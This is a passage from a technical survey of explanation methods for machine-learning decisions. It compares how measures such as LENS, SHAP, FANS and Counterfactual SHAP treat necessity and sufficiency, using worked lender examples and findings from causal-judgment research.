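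Their example is a table of 100 loan applicants, half of whom have a degree. The lender approves 5 of the 50 graduates and 10 of the 50 non-graduates. Two measures of how necessary a degree is for a loan are the converse, which is the share of approved applicants who have a degree (1/3), and the inverse, which is the share of non-graduates who were denied (4/5). Watson and colleagues find 1/3 the more sensible answer, because most approved applicants had no degree. The 4/5 reflects how often lacking a degree goes with denial, which they count as a kind of sufficiency. The two measures agree if factor and decision occur together exactly as often as neither occurs, or if the decision never occurs without the factor.

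They direct this criticism at Pearl and say that it holds even if the 100 people come from an experiment that assigned degrees at random. But 4/5 is not Pearl's PN either. His PN is the fraction of the 5 approved graduates who would have been denied without their degrees. In such an experiment, about 10 of the 50 graduates would have got a loan without a degree. Those 10 could include all 5 of the approved graduates or none of them, so Pearl's PN could be anything from 0 to 1. The example is a good argument against the simple inverse, but it doesn't settle whether the converse is better than a causal measure.

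The converse also depends on how common the factor is. At Lender A, 4/5 of denied applicants have high debt. If only one applicant in ten had high debt and the other faults stayed as common as before, that share would fall to 4/13, even though neither Lender A's rule nor the effect of debt had changed. Pearl's PN would stay at 3/4, because three quarters of the applicants denied with high debt would still be those who would get the loan if their debt were low.

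A common factor can look necessary even when the model ignores it. Suppose Lender A records star signs, which are all equally common, but never uses them. "Not a Leo" then has a necessity of 11/12, higher than the 4/5 for low income with high debt. A reviewer worried that an unrestricted list of factors would lead to senseless explanations, and Watson and colleagues replied that factors which explain nothing should score low on both measures. But "not a Leo" scores low only on sufficiency, at 5/16, and the sufficiency threshold keeps it out of the results.

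Two methods from 2026 define necessity by intervention. *Beyond Sufficiency* explains a prediction by selecting stretches of a time series. The selection's necessity is the probability that the prediction changes when the model gets only the other stretches, given that the selected stretches alone preserve the prediction. Chen and colleagues likewise call a region of inputs necessary if the output would not fall in the given range were the input not placed in that region.

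### How the tests were scored

Watson and colleagues compared LENS with SHAP on 50 inputs from the German credit data and 25 emails from a spam dataset. For each size k, they took SHAP's k highest-ranked features and measured how sufficient they were as a set. The sets from LENS were more sufficient at every size.

However, for each k the test used the LENS subset with the highest sufficiency, so SHAP's top k features could not score higher except through sampling error. The test does show that SHAP's top features are often not the most sufficient set of their size, which matters to anyone who gives the top three as the reasons for a decision. At Lender A, the SHAP and LENS subsets would be equally sufficient at every size.

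The comparison with Anchors has a similar problem. On 100 German credit inputs with a threshold of 0.9, the rule from Anchors fell below the threshold 14% of the time. The factors from LENS never did, because LENS discards any that fall below it. Anchors samples adaptively and accepts a chance of error, which is 10% unless the user changes it. Watson and colleagues concede in an appendix that Anchors might match LENS with a stricter setting. They kept the default because they expected most practitioners to do so. The Alan Turing Institute lists other drawbacks of Anchors: it has to divide continuous features into bins, it needs many samples, and it may find no rule if the required precision is too high.

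A neural network classed the short film review "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. The anchor contained six of the seven words, while LENS found that either "choose" or "even" was enough alone. The explanation can also depend on the reference, which determines what replaces a removed word. The usual replacement is a placeholder for unknown words, but this network classed the placeholder itself as positive. For another review, "read book forget movie", Watson and colleagues used "plate" instead, and found that "read", "forget" and "movie" were together sufficient for the network's mistaken positive label.

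In a comparison on 50 people from the Adult data, LENS found lower-cost changes than DiCE for the vast majority. Here too, LENS had cost in its preference order and the comparison measured cost, whereas DiCE gives up some closeness for variety. The results for one person, a 42-year-old government employee, were less one-sided. LENS offered a change of education or of marital status at a cost of 1 each, but its other three options cost between 12.2 and 19.3. DiCE's five options cost between 3.2 and 11.6. The average cost was higher for LENS, at 9.2 against 6.8. Because changing education or marital status qualified on its own, LENS could not offer any combination that included either. Someone who can change neither would be left with the three options that cost 12.2 or more.

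The last test compared recourse with and without causal links between features. It used one rejected applicant, a 23-year-old man with a skilled job, and 100 reference people whom the model had approved. When features were treated as independent, the suggestions included a better job and a loan of 30 months instead of 45. Watson and colleagues then fitted equations to an assumed causal diagram, so that changing one feature also changed those it affects. The suggestions shifted towards features early in the diagram, and included turning 24 and being female. This shows that the context changes the answer, but the suggestions are of little use as advice. The threshold was also set to 0, and at that value the definition doesn't require a suggestion to ever work.

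### The cost of checking every set

LENS has to consider every factor on the list, and with d features there are 2^d − 1 non-empty sets. That is 511 for the nine features in the German credit data and about 134 million for 27 features. The preference order reduces the number of tests, because once LENS accepts a short factor, it can skip every longer one that contains it. For Lender A, LENS tests twelve of the fifteen sets at τ = 1 and eight at τ = 0.6.

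In 2021, Watson and colleagues wrote that being unable to list every set is "a feature, not a bug", because people can't use an explanation that cites many causes. In their 2022 version, they add that the problem is NP-hard only in the worst case, and that suitable preferences can make it much easier. They also recommend describing the input at a higher level. In the spam test, they divided each email into about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line, instead of treating every word as a feature.

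The reply works if short sufficient sets exist. With 27 features, there are only 20,853 sets of four or fewer, which is few enough to search. But the tree ensembles that Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva studied had minimal sufficient sets of nine features on average. When the minimal sets are that large, limiting explanations to four features would usually mean accepting a lower τ, so the explanations would sometimes fail. Grouping features shortens the list by making each item vaguer. For example, if the explanation is the first sentence of an email, we don't learn which words in it mattered.

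### Are these the building blocks of all explanations?

If necessity and sufficiency are the building blocks of all successful explanations, they should account for what people accept as the cause of an event. Psychologists have found that people also consider how normal the cause was. In *Normality and actual causal strength*, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) discuss a receptionist who runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. Both actions were needed to cause the problem, yet people blame the professor's action more if professors are not supposed to take pens.

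Icard and colleagues explain this with a measure that mixes necessity and sufficiency. For a cause C with necessity N and sufficiency S, its strength is

$$\kappa=\bigl(1-P(C)\bigr)\,N+P(C)\,S,$$

where P(C) is how readily people imagine C happening, which they assume is higher for events that are common or permitted. Let A be the other cause. If the outcome needs both, N is 1 and S is P(A), so κ falls as C becomes more normal. If either is enough and both occurred, N is 0 and S is 1. Then κ equals P(C), and an abnormal cause should seem weaker.

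The second prediction was new and is hard to derive from explanations based on blame. In one experiment, Billy and Suzy enter a room and set off a motion detector. Icard and colleagues varied whether the detector needed one person or two, and whether Billy was supposed to be there. A second experiment used statistically unusual events instead of forbidden ones. Each experiment used four stories, and people rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the event in question was a cause.

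| Experiment | Both causes needed: abnormal | Both causes needed: normal | Either enough: abnormal | Either enough: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts, 426 people | 5.61 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Unusual events, 370 people | 5.58 | 4.58 | 3.89 | 4.67 |

Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, tested another prediction of the model, that the effect of one factor's abnormality depends on how abnormal the other factor is. They found robust evidence for it with 1,000 people judging moral norms and 3,000 judging whether devices worked properly.

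These results support the idea that people use both necessity and sufficiency, but they fit poorly with Watson and colleagues' converse measure of necessity. Suppose again that half of applicants have a low income and one in ten has high debt. An applicant with only those two faults needed both to be denied by Lender A. Icard and colleagues' formula gives debt a strength of 0.95 and income 0.55, so we would expect people to name the debt. The converse measure ranks income higher, because every denied applicant has a low income and only 4/13 have high debt. Common factors score well on this measure, but people tend to pick the rarer factor when both were needed.

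Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, doubt that people weigh necessity and sufficiency separately. They propose that people imagine alternatives that are likely and close to what happened, then judge a cause by its correlation with the outcome across those alternatives. In their example, Alice wins a game by drawing a green ball from a box where one ball in ten is green and a blue ball from a box where four in ten are blue. Suppose that, for each box, people keep Alice's actual draw half the time and otherwise redraw at random. They then imagine green 55% of the time and blue 70% of the time. Winning has a correlation of 0.72 with green and 0.52 with blue, so green is the stronger cause.

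Both models fitted the data from nine earlier studies well. Quillien and Lucas then ran new experiments with more complicated causal structures, and their own model did better. This counts against Icard and colleagues' formula, but less clearly against the building blocks. In simple cases, the correlation is

$$\bigl[P(E\mid C)-P(E\mid \text{not }C)\bigr]\times\frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_E},$$

where σ is the standard deviation across the imagined alternatives. If nothing confounds C with E and C never prevents E, the term in brackets is Pearl's PNS, the probability that C is both necessary and sufficient. For the green ball it is 0.7. People may therefore still be using necessity and sufficiency, but as one quantity that they rescale according to how much the cause and the outcome vary.

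Other cases are harder for any simple test of necessity. Mike knocks over a bottle, Jack reaches out to catch it, and Peter pushes Jack away. Mike and Peter were both necessary for the spill, but people usually call Mike the greater cause. In *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*, O'Neill, Henne and colleagues asked 626 people about versions of this story. On a scale from 0 to 1, Mike scored 0.80 as a cause and Peter 0.53 when Jack was unlikely to catch the bottle, compared with 0.69 and 0.60 when Jack was a skilled juggler. Both models predict a narrower gap in the second case, because Peter's push matters only in alternatives where Jack would have caught the bottle. A follow-up with 2,086 people and five new stories gave weaker evidence overall, and the results varied considerably between stories.

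The question is still open. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) reports that a new model, which also specifies the mental steps involved, did as well as the leading ones. *Counterfactual Simulation in Causal Cognition* notes that some scholars deny that causation requires counterfactuals. Even those who define causation in terms of necessity and sufficiency can disagree about what the two terms mean. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), Beckers combines six definitions of sufficiency with two of necessity to get twelve definitions of causation.

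All these experiments test which cause people would name, but an explanation can also succeed by helping someone predict or change a decision. Watson and colleagues left user studies of LENS for later work. Ribeiro and colleagues ran one for Anchors, and people given the rules predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely, and with less effort, than people given linear explanations or none. This is evidence that sufficient conditions can be useful, but the study did not test whether adding information about necessity would help.

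## Do attribution scores measure sufficiency, necessity or both?

A feature's SHAP score can be derived from either sufficiency or necessity, so it doesn't specifically measure how sufficient the feature was. Two of the frameworks described so far do link attributions to sufficiency. Watson and colleagues write SHAP's value function as a sufficiency, and Mothilal and Tan hold that attribution methods aim at beta. But the score is the average increase in the value function when the feature is added, taken over every order of adding features. Starting from necessity instead gives the same average.

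### One average for two properties

Let v(S) be the chance that the decision stands if we keep the person's values for the features in S and redraw the rest from the reference. This is the sufficiency of S. Let w(S) be the chance that the decision changes if we redraw the features in S and keep the rest, which is the necessity of S. Redrawing S means keeping everything outside it, so

$$w(S)=1-v(F\setminus S).$$

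Game theorists call w the *dual* of v. To compare their Shapley values, take a feature i and a set S that doesn't contain it, and let T be all the remaining features. The marginal contribution of i to S under w is

$$w(S\cup\{i\})-w(S)=v(F\setminus S)-v\bigl(F\setminus(S\cup\{i\})\bigr)=v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T).$$

So i adds as much necessity to S as it adds sufficiency to T. The Shapley formula gives these two contributions the same weight, because |T| = |F| − |S| − 1 and replacing S with T only swaps the two factorials in |S|!(|F| − |S| − 1)!. As S ranges over all subsets of features without i, T does too, so the Shapley values under v and w are equal for every feature, whatever the model and the reference. This property is called *self-duality*.

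The two lenders get the same SHAP scores against a single faultless reference because a lender's sufficiency and necessity functions have the same Shapley values. Lender B denies an applicant whose faults are S exactly when Lender A approves an applicant who has all the faults except S, so Lender B's sufficiency function is Lender A's necessity function. The 7/12 for income therefore measures how necessary low income is as much as how sufficient it is.

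With only two features, the mixture is easy to write down:

$$\phi_i=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\,w(\{i\}).$$

With two features, the score for feature i is the average of how much keeping only i raises the chance of the decision and how often redrawing only i changes the decision. With more features, the average also includes the intermediate cases, where some of the other features are kept and the rest are redrawn.

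LIME, unlike SHAP, can treat necessity and sufficiency unequally. With equal weights it is as neutral as SHAP and gives both lenders the same coefficients. But LIME normally gives more weight to variants that resemble the applicant, which test necessity because they change only a feature or two. In the extreme case described earlier, LIME's coefficients for income, 1 at Lender A and 0 at Lender B, equal w({income}) at the two lenders. So a LIME explanation that concentrates on close variants measures something near necessity, the opposite of what Mothilal and Tan's account would suggest.

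### A mixed reference breaks the tie

The tie between the lenders depends on the reference as well as on self-duality. Suppose we compare the applicant with all four faults to a population in which each fault independently affects half of people. At Lender A, v is 5/16 with nothing kept, 5/8 with income kept, and 1 with income and debt kept. At Lender B, the values are 11/16, 1 and 1. Averaging over the 24 orders gives these scores.

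| Feature | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 83/192 | 29/192 |
| High debt | 27/192 | 21/192 |
| Short history | 11/192 | 5/192 |
| Small savings | 11/192 | 5/192 |
| Total | 132/192 | 60/192 |

Self-duality still holds at each lender separately, but Lender B's sufficiency function is no longer Lender A's necessity function. Lender B denies a person exactly when Lender A would approve that person's opposite, someone with every fault the person lacks and none the person has. Replacing everyone with their opposite leaves a half-and-half population unchanged, so the scores for this denial at Lender B are the same as the scores for Lender A's approval of an applicant with no faults.

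Income's average contribution at each place in the order shows where the gap comes from.

| Place of income in the order | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| Second | 5/12 | 5/24 |
| Third | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Fourth | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average | 83/192 | 29/192 |

The first row is the gain in sufficiency from keeping income alone. It equals half of Pearl's PNS for income, which is 5/8 at both lenders, so the gain is also the same at both. The fourth row is the necessity of income, since it compares the full record with one in which only income varies. Redrawing income gives a sound value half the time, which reverses the denial at Lender A but never at Lender B.

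An applicant who sees only the average can't recover the rows from it. A score of 29/192 could come from a feature that is never decisive alone, or from one that matters a lot at a lender that denies most people anyway. Lender B denies 11/16 of this population, which leaves only 5/16 to divide among the four features. Reporting the first and last rows instead of the average would take two numbers per feature and give the applicant much more information. Those numbers would be 5/16 and 1/2 at Lender A, and 5/16 and 0 at Lender B.

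### Credit for irrelevant features

Averaging over many sets also gives credit to features that played no part in the decision about the person. For the applicant to Lender B whose only faults are low income and high debt, income is the only relevant feature in the logical sense. Against the mixed population, SHAP gives income the largest score, 69/192, but it also gives 13/192 to debt and −11/192 each to history and savings.

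Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) presents classifiers for which this happens even with exactly calculated values, so approximation error can't be the cause. The SHAP software, which approximates the values, almost never produced the same ranking of features as the exact calculation. A follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), proves that functions with such misleading rankings exist for any number of features above two or three.

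One of their examples is a function of four yes-or-no features that returns 1 if the fourth feature is 1 and exactly two of the other three are 1. We could read it as a bank's rule to refer an application to a human reviewer if it arrived online and passed exactly two of three automatic checks. If an online application passed all three checks, the bank doesn't refer it, and wouldn't have referred it if it had arrived on paper. The three checks together form the only minimal sufficient set, and the online channel is irrelevant.

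If all sixteen inputs are equally likely, the SHAP scores are 33/192 for the online channel and −23/192 for each check, so ranking features by the size of their scores puts the irrelevant one first. The channel scores high because applying online doubles the chance of a referral on average, from 3/16 to 3/8. Applying online has no effect once all three checks are in place, but SHAP adds the channel before at least one of them in three quarters of the orders.

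One can defend SHAP on the grounds that it measures something different. It divides the difference between the model's average output and this person's output among the features, and on average the online channel does push towards a referral. The positive sign even shows that the channel pushed against the bank's decision. Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, also describe SHAP as measuring contributions relative to the expected value, not whether a feature was critical, but they see this as the source of the problem.

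The sign doesn't always help, though. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a two-feature example in which the model outputs 1 whenever x₁ is 1. If x₁ is 0, the output is −1/2 when x₂ is 0 and 3/2 when x₂ is 1. For a person with both features at 1, only x₁ matters, because it guarantees an output of 1. Yet its SHAP score is 0. Fixing x₁ first raises the average output from 3/4 to 1, fixing it after x₂ lowers the average from 5/4 to 1, and the two changes cancel. The irrelevant x₂ gets 1/4. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a general version in which the irrelevant feature's score can be arbitrarily large while the relevant feature's score stays at 0. It also constructs smooth models with the same defect, so the defect doesn't depend on outputs that jump.

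I think the defence works for a developer who wants to know which inputs tend to move the score, but not for a bank that presents the top SHAP features as its reasons for one decision. An applicant would reasonably take a reason to be something the decision depended on.

### Corrected SHAP scores

The Shapley formula accepts any value function, so one can try to repair SHAP by changing only that function. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) blame all the known failures on SHAP's use of the expected output as its value function, and propose several replacements that fix some or all of these failures.

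A mild repair is to measure how often the output matches the person's, instead of averaging the output itself. In the two-feature example, this gives x₁ a score of 1/2 and x₂ a score of 0. For the referral rule, whose output is already 0 or 1, it only reverses the signs of the scores.

A stricter replacement that works for both sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the decision and to 0 otherwise. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) points out that this requires only a way to decide whether a set of fixed features is sufficient. An irrelevant feature always scores 0, because adding it never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. Under the referral rule, each check scores 1/3 and the online channel scores 0.

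Feature attribution can be compared to voting. In 1954, Shapley and Shubik measured a voter's power by the chance that the voter is critical to a winning coalition. In feature attribution, the fixed features are the coalition, which wins if it is sufficient for the decision.

For the applicant with four faults, the corrected scores are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12 and 1/12 at both lenders. These are the SHAP scores against a faultless reference, because under rules like these a set of faults guarantees a denial exactly when it produces one with everything else sound. The correction therefore removes the credit for irrelevant features but restores the tie between the lenders. Self-duality makes the tie unavoidable. The dual of the new function is 1 when S can change the decision and 0 when it can't, so change sets would give the same scores as sufficient sets.

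Some voting indices that aren't self-dual distinguish the lenders. Létoffé, Huang and colleagues note that several attribution scores based on minimal sufficient sets match indices from voting theory. The Deegan–Packel index gives each minimal sufficient set an equal share and divides that share equally among its members. Income then gets 5/12 at Lender A and 1/3 at Lender B, where it ties with debt. The Holler–Packel index is based on how many minimal sufficient sets contain the feature. At Lender B, it ranks debt, which is in two sets, above income, which is in one. That ranking seems perverse for a lender that denies everyone with a low income, so distinguishing the lenders isn't enough to make an index a good explanation.

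The stricter value function also ignores near-certainty, so a set of features that fixes the decision for all but one input in a million counts for no more than an empty set. When the model is large, it can also be hard to decide whether a set is sufficient, and computing a Shapley value may require doing so for very many sets.

### Looking for features that have both properties

Instead of asking which property a score measures, one can search for features that have both. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) does this for models with numerical scores. Let f(x) be the person's score, let f_S(x) be the average score when we keep the features in S and redraw the rest, and let f_∅(x) be the average when we keep nothing. With absolute differences as the distance, the two gaps are

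$$\Delta_{\text{suf}}(S)=|f(x)-f_S(x)|,\qquad \Delta_{\text{nec}}(S)=|f_{F\setminus S}(x)-f_\varnothing(x)|.$$

A set S is sufficient if the first gap is small, because S alone then nearly reproduces the score. It is necessary if the second gap is small, because the score then returns to about the average without S. This condition is stricter than the usual one, which only requires the score to change when we redraw S, because the remaining features must also carry almost no information.

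The method looks for a set of at most τ features that minimises

$$\alpha\,\Delta_{\text{suf}}(S)+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{nec}}(S),$$

where α (unrelated to Mothilal and Tan's alpha) sets the balance. If the minimum is ε, the sufficiency gap is at most ε/α and the necessity gap at most ε/(1 − α), so any α strictly between 0 and 1 controls both. For the applicant with all four faults and the mixed population, the gaps are as follows.

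| Set | Sufficiency gap, A | Necessity gap, A | Sufficiency gap, B | Necessity gap, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3/8 | 3/16 | 0 | 5/16 |
| Income, debt | 0 | 3/16 | 0 | 1/16 |

At Lender B, income alone is fully sufficient for the denial but not at all necessary, because the other three faults would still guarantee a denial without it. Adding debt nearly closes the necessity gap. If we allow two features and weight the gaps equally, income and debt are the best pair at both lenders. The pair is a fair summary of each denial, but it doesn't show that fixing income alone would satisfy Lender A.

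The paper also proves that separately chosen sufficient and necessary sets must overlap if the gaps are less than half the distance between the person's score and the average, and at least one of the sets keeps its property when we add more features. If both sets keep their properties, their union is both sufficient and necessary, and the overlap makes it smaller than the two sizes added together. This result is a graded analogue of the hitting-set duality, in which every sufficient set shares a member with every change set.

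There is also a link to Shapley values. Treat S as one player and all the other features as a second player, and let a coalition's value be minus the distance between the score it produces and the person's real score. There are only two orders, so the Shapley value of S is

$$\phi_S=\tfrac12\bigl[\,|f(x)-f_\varnothing(x)|-|f(x)-f_S(x)|\,\bigr]+\tfrac12\,|f(x)-f_{F\setminus S}(x)|.$$

The first half rewards sufficiency and the second rewards necessity. By the triangle inequality, φ_S is at least |f(x) − f_∅(x)| minus the combined objective with α = 1/2. Minimising the objective therefore raises a lower bound on the Shapley value of the whole set. For income and debt at Lender B, the bound is exact, with both sides equal to 9/32. This is consistent with self-duality, since here too the Shapley value weights the two properties equally.

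### What changes in the experiments

On tabular data, the balance between sufficiency and necessity affected which features were chosen. One test used a synthetic regression with ten features, and another used a random forest that predicts from ten features whether Californians earn over $50,000. For 100 records in each, the study varied α from 0 to 1 and measured how far the chosen set moved from the purely necessary one. With three features allowed, the set changed steadily as α increased. With nine allowed in the regression, it hardly changed until α passed 0.8.

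The image tests are easier to interpret. For a network that detects bleeding in brain scans, the sufficient sets covered one or two of the bleeds in a scan but never all of them. The necessary sets covered at least part of every bleed, because the network would still have detected any bleed left out of the set. A doctor who wants to know everything the network responded to would need the necessary set.

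On 20 of these scans, many existing methods, including a version of SHAP, found small sufficient sets at some settings, but none found necessary ones. The new method did, but its sets were larger. It had an advantage because it optimised the quantities that the test measured. The other methods' failure is still informative, because people often assume that the prediction would have been different without the highlighted region.

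Another test used a network that recognises smiles in photographs of celebrities. The sufficient set was little more than the mouth. But the mouth wasn't necessary, because when a generative model redrew it to match the rest of the face, the new mouth was smiling too. The necessary set also included the dimples and eyes, and when the model redrew the whole set, half of the new faces had no smile.

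This result depends heavily on how the generative model filled in the missing parts. It filled in a smile based on the dimples, so the dimples would count towards necessity even if the network used only the mouth. The same problem arises for SHAP in Merrick and Taly's example of a moving company. If the mouth were redrawn without regard to the rest of the face, it might well be necessary. The paper acknowledges that the choice of reference determines what counts as sufficient and necessary, and leaves how to choose one to later work.

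### Estimating PNS in two stages

*Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduces FANS, which scores features by a version of Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). The paper begins with features that ordinary tests can't tell apart. Suppose a model returns 1 if x₁ − x₂ > 1 and 0 otherwise, and all three features are 1 in the input and 0 in the reference. Mixing values from the two never changes the output, so x₁ and x₃ both score 0, although the model uses x₁ and ignores x₃. FANS also tests similar inputs, where changing x₁ may change the output but changing x₃ never can.

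The cause in FANS is the act of perturbing a set of features s, and the effect is a change in the prediction. Its PN and PS are

- **PN:** among cases where perturbing s changed the prediction, the share where perturbing the other features instead would have left it unchanged.
- **PS:** among cases where perturbing the other features left the prediction unchanged, the share where perturbing s would have changed it.

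The names PN and PS are reversed relative to the terms used here. PN is the probability that s was also sufficient in cases where it was necessary, and PS is the probability that s was also necessary in cases where it was sufficient. PNS is the sum of the two, each weighted by the frequency of the cases it starts from, as in Tian and Pearl's identity.

Strictly, the alternative to perturbing s is to leave the input unchanged, but then the prediction would never change and PN would always be 1. FANS instead perturbs all the other features, which makes PN informative but means it is not quite Pearl's quantity.

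FANS estimates each probability in two stages. For PS, the first stage collects inputs that resemble the person on the other features and whose predictions barely change when FANS perturbs those features. It resamples the observed data, giving more weight to inputs that fit both conditions well. The second stage perturbs s in each of these inputs and counts how often the prediction changes. Each perturbation has a 1/2 probability of replacing each feature in the set with its reference value. For PN, FANS swaps the two perturbations and the two outcomes. FANS can then use gradient descent to search for the set with the highest PNS.

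Chen and Cai's team tested FANS on three image datasets and three graph datasets. On the image datasets, its error on a standard measure of faithfulness to the model was 26% to 47% lower than the next best method's. On Citeseer, a network of scientific papers, removing the features that FANS ranked highest changed 76% of predictions, compared with 52% for the next best method. Only one dataset had a known correct explanation. On that dataset, FANS found 58% of the important features, while two other methods found 60% and 62%.

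The most useful test for this question was to remove one half of FANS at a time. The selected features preserved the prediction less well without the sufficiency part, and removing them changed the prediction less often without the necessity part.

### Time series and regions

Two papers from 2026 extend the joint approach. *Beyond Sufficiency* applies it to time series with a method called TimePNS. It first learns which stretches of a recording are enough to preserve the prediction, along with a model of the hidden factors that produced the recording. It then alters those factors one at a time, measures how much the classifier's confidence drops, and uses the drops to refine the selection of stretches.

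The second step matters because a selection can be sufficient but almost entirely dispensable, as one epilepsy recording shows. Three methods each selected half of the recording, and all three selections preserved the prediction. Removing the selection made by TimeX, an earlier method, reduced the classifier's confidence by only 0.001. The reduction was 0.514 for its successor, TimeX++, and 0.740 for TimePNS.

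On three synthetic datasets where the important stretches are known, TimePNS also ranked those stretches best overall. It scored 0.746, 0.919 and 0.857 out of 1, against 0.688, 0.896 and 0.832 for the best alternatives. But it tended to miss more of the important stretches. On the first dataset its recall was 0.32, while another method reached 0.43.

The paper's motivating example is less convincing. In it, a heart recording has two patterns, either of which is enough alone to preserve a diagnosis of a heart attack. Masking the first pattern reverses the diagnosis, while masking the second does not. But if the second pattern is enough alone, masking the first should not change the diagnosis unless something else in the recording counts against a heart attack.

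The regional method of Chen and colleagues, SNRE, draws a curved boundary around a region of inputs and adjusts it to maximise

$$P(\text{output in the target range}\mid\text{inside})\times P(\text{output outside the range}\mid\text{outside}).$$

On the German credit data, this product was 0.750 for SNRE, compared with 0.546 for FANS, 0.507 for LENS and 0.458 for LEWIS. On three other datasets, SNRE scored between 0.950 and 0.988. The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage because they return features or scores, which the researchers had to convert into box-shaped regions. A decision-tree method that produces regions directly scored 0.720 on the German data, not far behind SNRE.

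The product that Chen and colleagues call a PNS differs from Pearl's PNS, which compares how the same person would fare under two different values. The product compares separate draws from inside and outside the region. For high debt at Lender A, with each fault in half of applicants, the product is 1/2 × 7/8 = 7/16, while Pearl's PNS is 3/8. The difference is larger for irrelevant features. If Lender A recorded star signs, "is a Leo" would have a PNS of 0 but a product of 5/16 × 11/16, or about 0.21.

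An uninformative region can therefore score up to 0.25. LENS scored 0.250 on a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, and the two factors of that score, 0.519 and 0.482, add up to almost exactly 1, as they would for a region unrelated to the output. LENS may still have chosen good features, since the conversion into boxes could have discarded what was useful about them.

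## When do attributions and counterfactuals give exactly the same scores?

One way to compare counterfactual explanations with attributions is to turn the counterfactuals into numbers too, by counting how often a person's counterfactuals change each feature. In 2023, Albini and colleagues proved that such a count can exactly equal a Shapley value if one adjusts both methods and accepts only counterfactuals without unnecessary changes.

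### Scores from counting changes

Suppose we have n counterfactuals for one person. The *frequency score* of a feature is the share of them in which its value differs from the person's:

$$\Psi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\bigl[x'^{(k)}_i\neq x_i\bigr].$$

Mothilal and Tan proposed this score, assuming that a feature matters more if more counterfactuals change it. For the applicant with all four faults at Lender A, the minimal changes are {income}, {debt, history} and {debt, savings}. Debt therefore scores 2/3, and income, history and savings score 1/3 each. Debt comes first only because it can be paired with either history or savings, even though improving income alone reverses the denial and reducing debt alone does not.

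The count can also give high scores to features that the model ignores. Albini, Long and colleagues warned in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2022) that a feature may change in many counterfactuals only because it is correlated with one that the model uses. If the counterfactuals are real people, this can happen without correlation. Suppose Lender A records star signs, all equally common, and we use approved applicants picked at random as counterfactuals. Star sign then scores about 11/12.

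### Counterfactuals as the reference

The 2022 paper approached the problem from the attribution side. SHAP compares a person with background data, usually either the full training set or everyone in it with the opposite decision. Both are the same for every applicant, so SHAP may compare a person with people in a very different position. Albini and colleagues instead used the person's own counterfactuals as the background data and called the method Counterfactual SHAP.

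For the applicant to Lender B whose only faults are low income and high debt, SHAP also gave nonzero scores to the three irrelevant features when the reference was the mixed population. The nearest counterfactual is the same person with a sound income. If SHAP uses this counterfactual as the reference, it gives income a score of 1 and the other features 0.

A Shapley value doesn't show whether a feature should increase or decrease, so Counterfactual SHAP adds a direction for each feature. The advice is to increase the feature if its average value across the counterfactuals is higher than the applicant's value, and to decrease it if the average is lower.

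Albini and Long's team tested Counterfactual SHAP on two credit datasets and one about wine quality, using the 100 nearest training examples with the opposite decision as counterfactuals. They simulated someone who changes only the few highest-scoring features, and measured how far those features had to move through the population's ranking before the decision changed. On all three datasets, Counterfactual SHAP led to smaller changes than ordinary SHAP more often than to larger ones. The altered inputs also lay closer to real examples. But the choice of whether to raise or lower each feature was tailored to each case for Counterfactual SHAP, while for ordinary SHAP it was based on correlations across the whole training set, so the better scores may explain only part of the advantage.

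Later experiments suggest that how people are matched to counterfactuals also matters. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) uses several versions of SHAP to choose which of a counterfactual's changes to keep. On four datasets, ordinary SHAP never reproduced the counterfactuals' full effect. Neither did versions that used counterfactuals as the reference but matched them to people at random or gave everyone the same ones. The version that succeeded matched people to counterfactuals so as to keep the total distance between them small.

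### Three adjustments

Counterfactual SHAP and the frequency score still measure different things, because SHAP uses the model's score, whereas a counterfactual only has to change the decision. Suppose a model denies applicants who score above 0.50, and a counterfactual lowers one applicant's score from 0.70 to 0.40 by changing income and debt. Undoing only the income change gives 0.60, and undoing only the debt change gives 0.55. Counterfactual SHAP then gives income 0.175 and debt 0.125. If we use the decision instead of the score, each feature gets 1/2, because undoing either change brings back the denial. Albini and colleagues' 2023 paper makes this replacement and calls the result Binary CF-SHAP.

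The two sets of scores also have different totals. Binary CF-SHAP scores always add up to 1, since the decision is 1 for the applicant and 0 for every counterfactual. Frequency scores add up to the average number of features changed per counterfactual, which is 5/3 for Lender A's three counterfactuals. The remedy is to give each counterfactual one unit of credit and divide it equally among the features it changes. Each feature in a two-feature change then gets 1/2 instead of 1.

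Equal division is fair only if the changes in a counterfactual all matter equally. Albini and colleagues therefore admit only *maximally sparse* counterfactuals. Let C be the set of changed features. A counterfactual is maximally sparse if undoing any of its changes, alone or together with others, restores the original decision:

$$F(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})\neq F(x')\quad\text{for every non-empty }S\subseteq C,$$

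where F is the decision and the features in S go back to the applicant's values. The condition does not require the fewest changes possible. Lender A's {debt, history} qualifies, although {income} is shorter.

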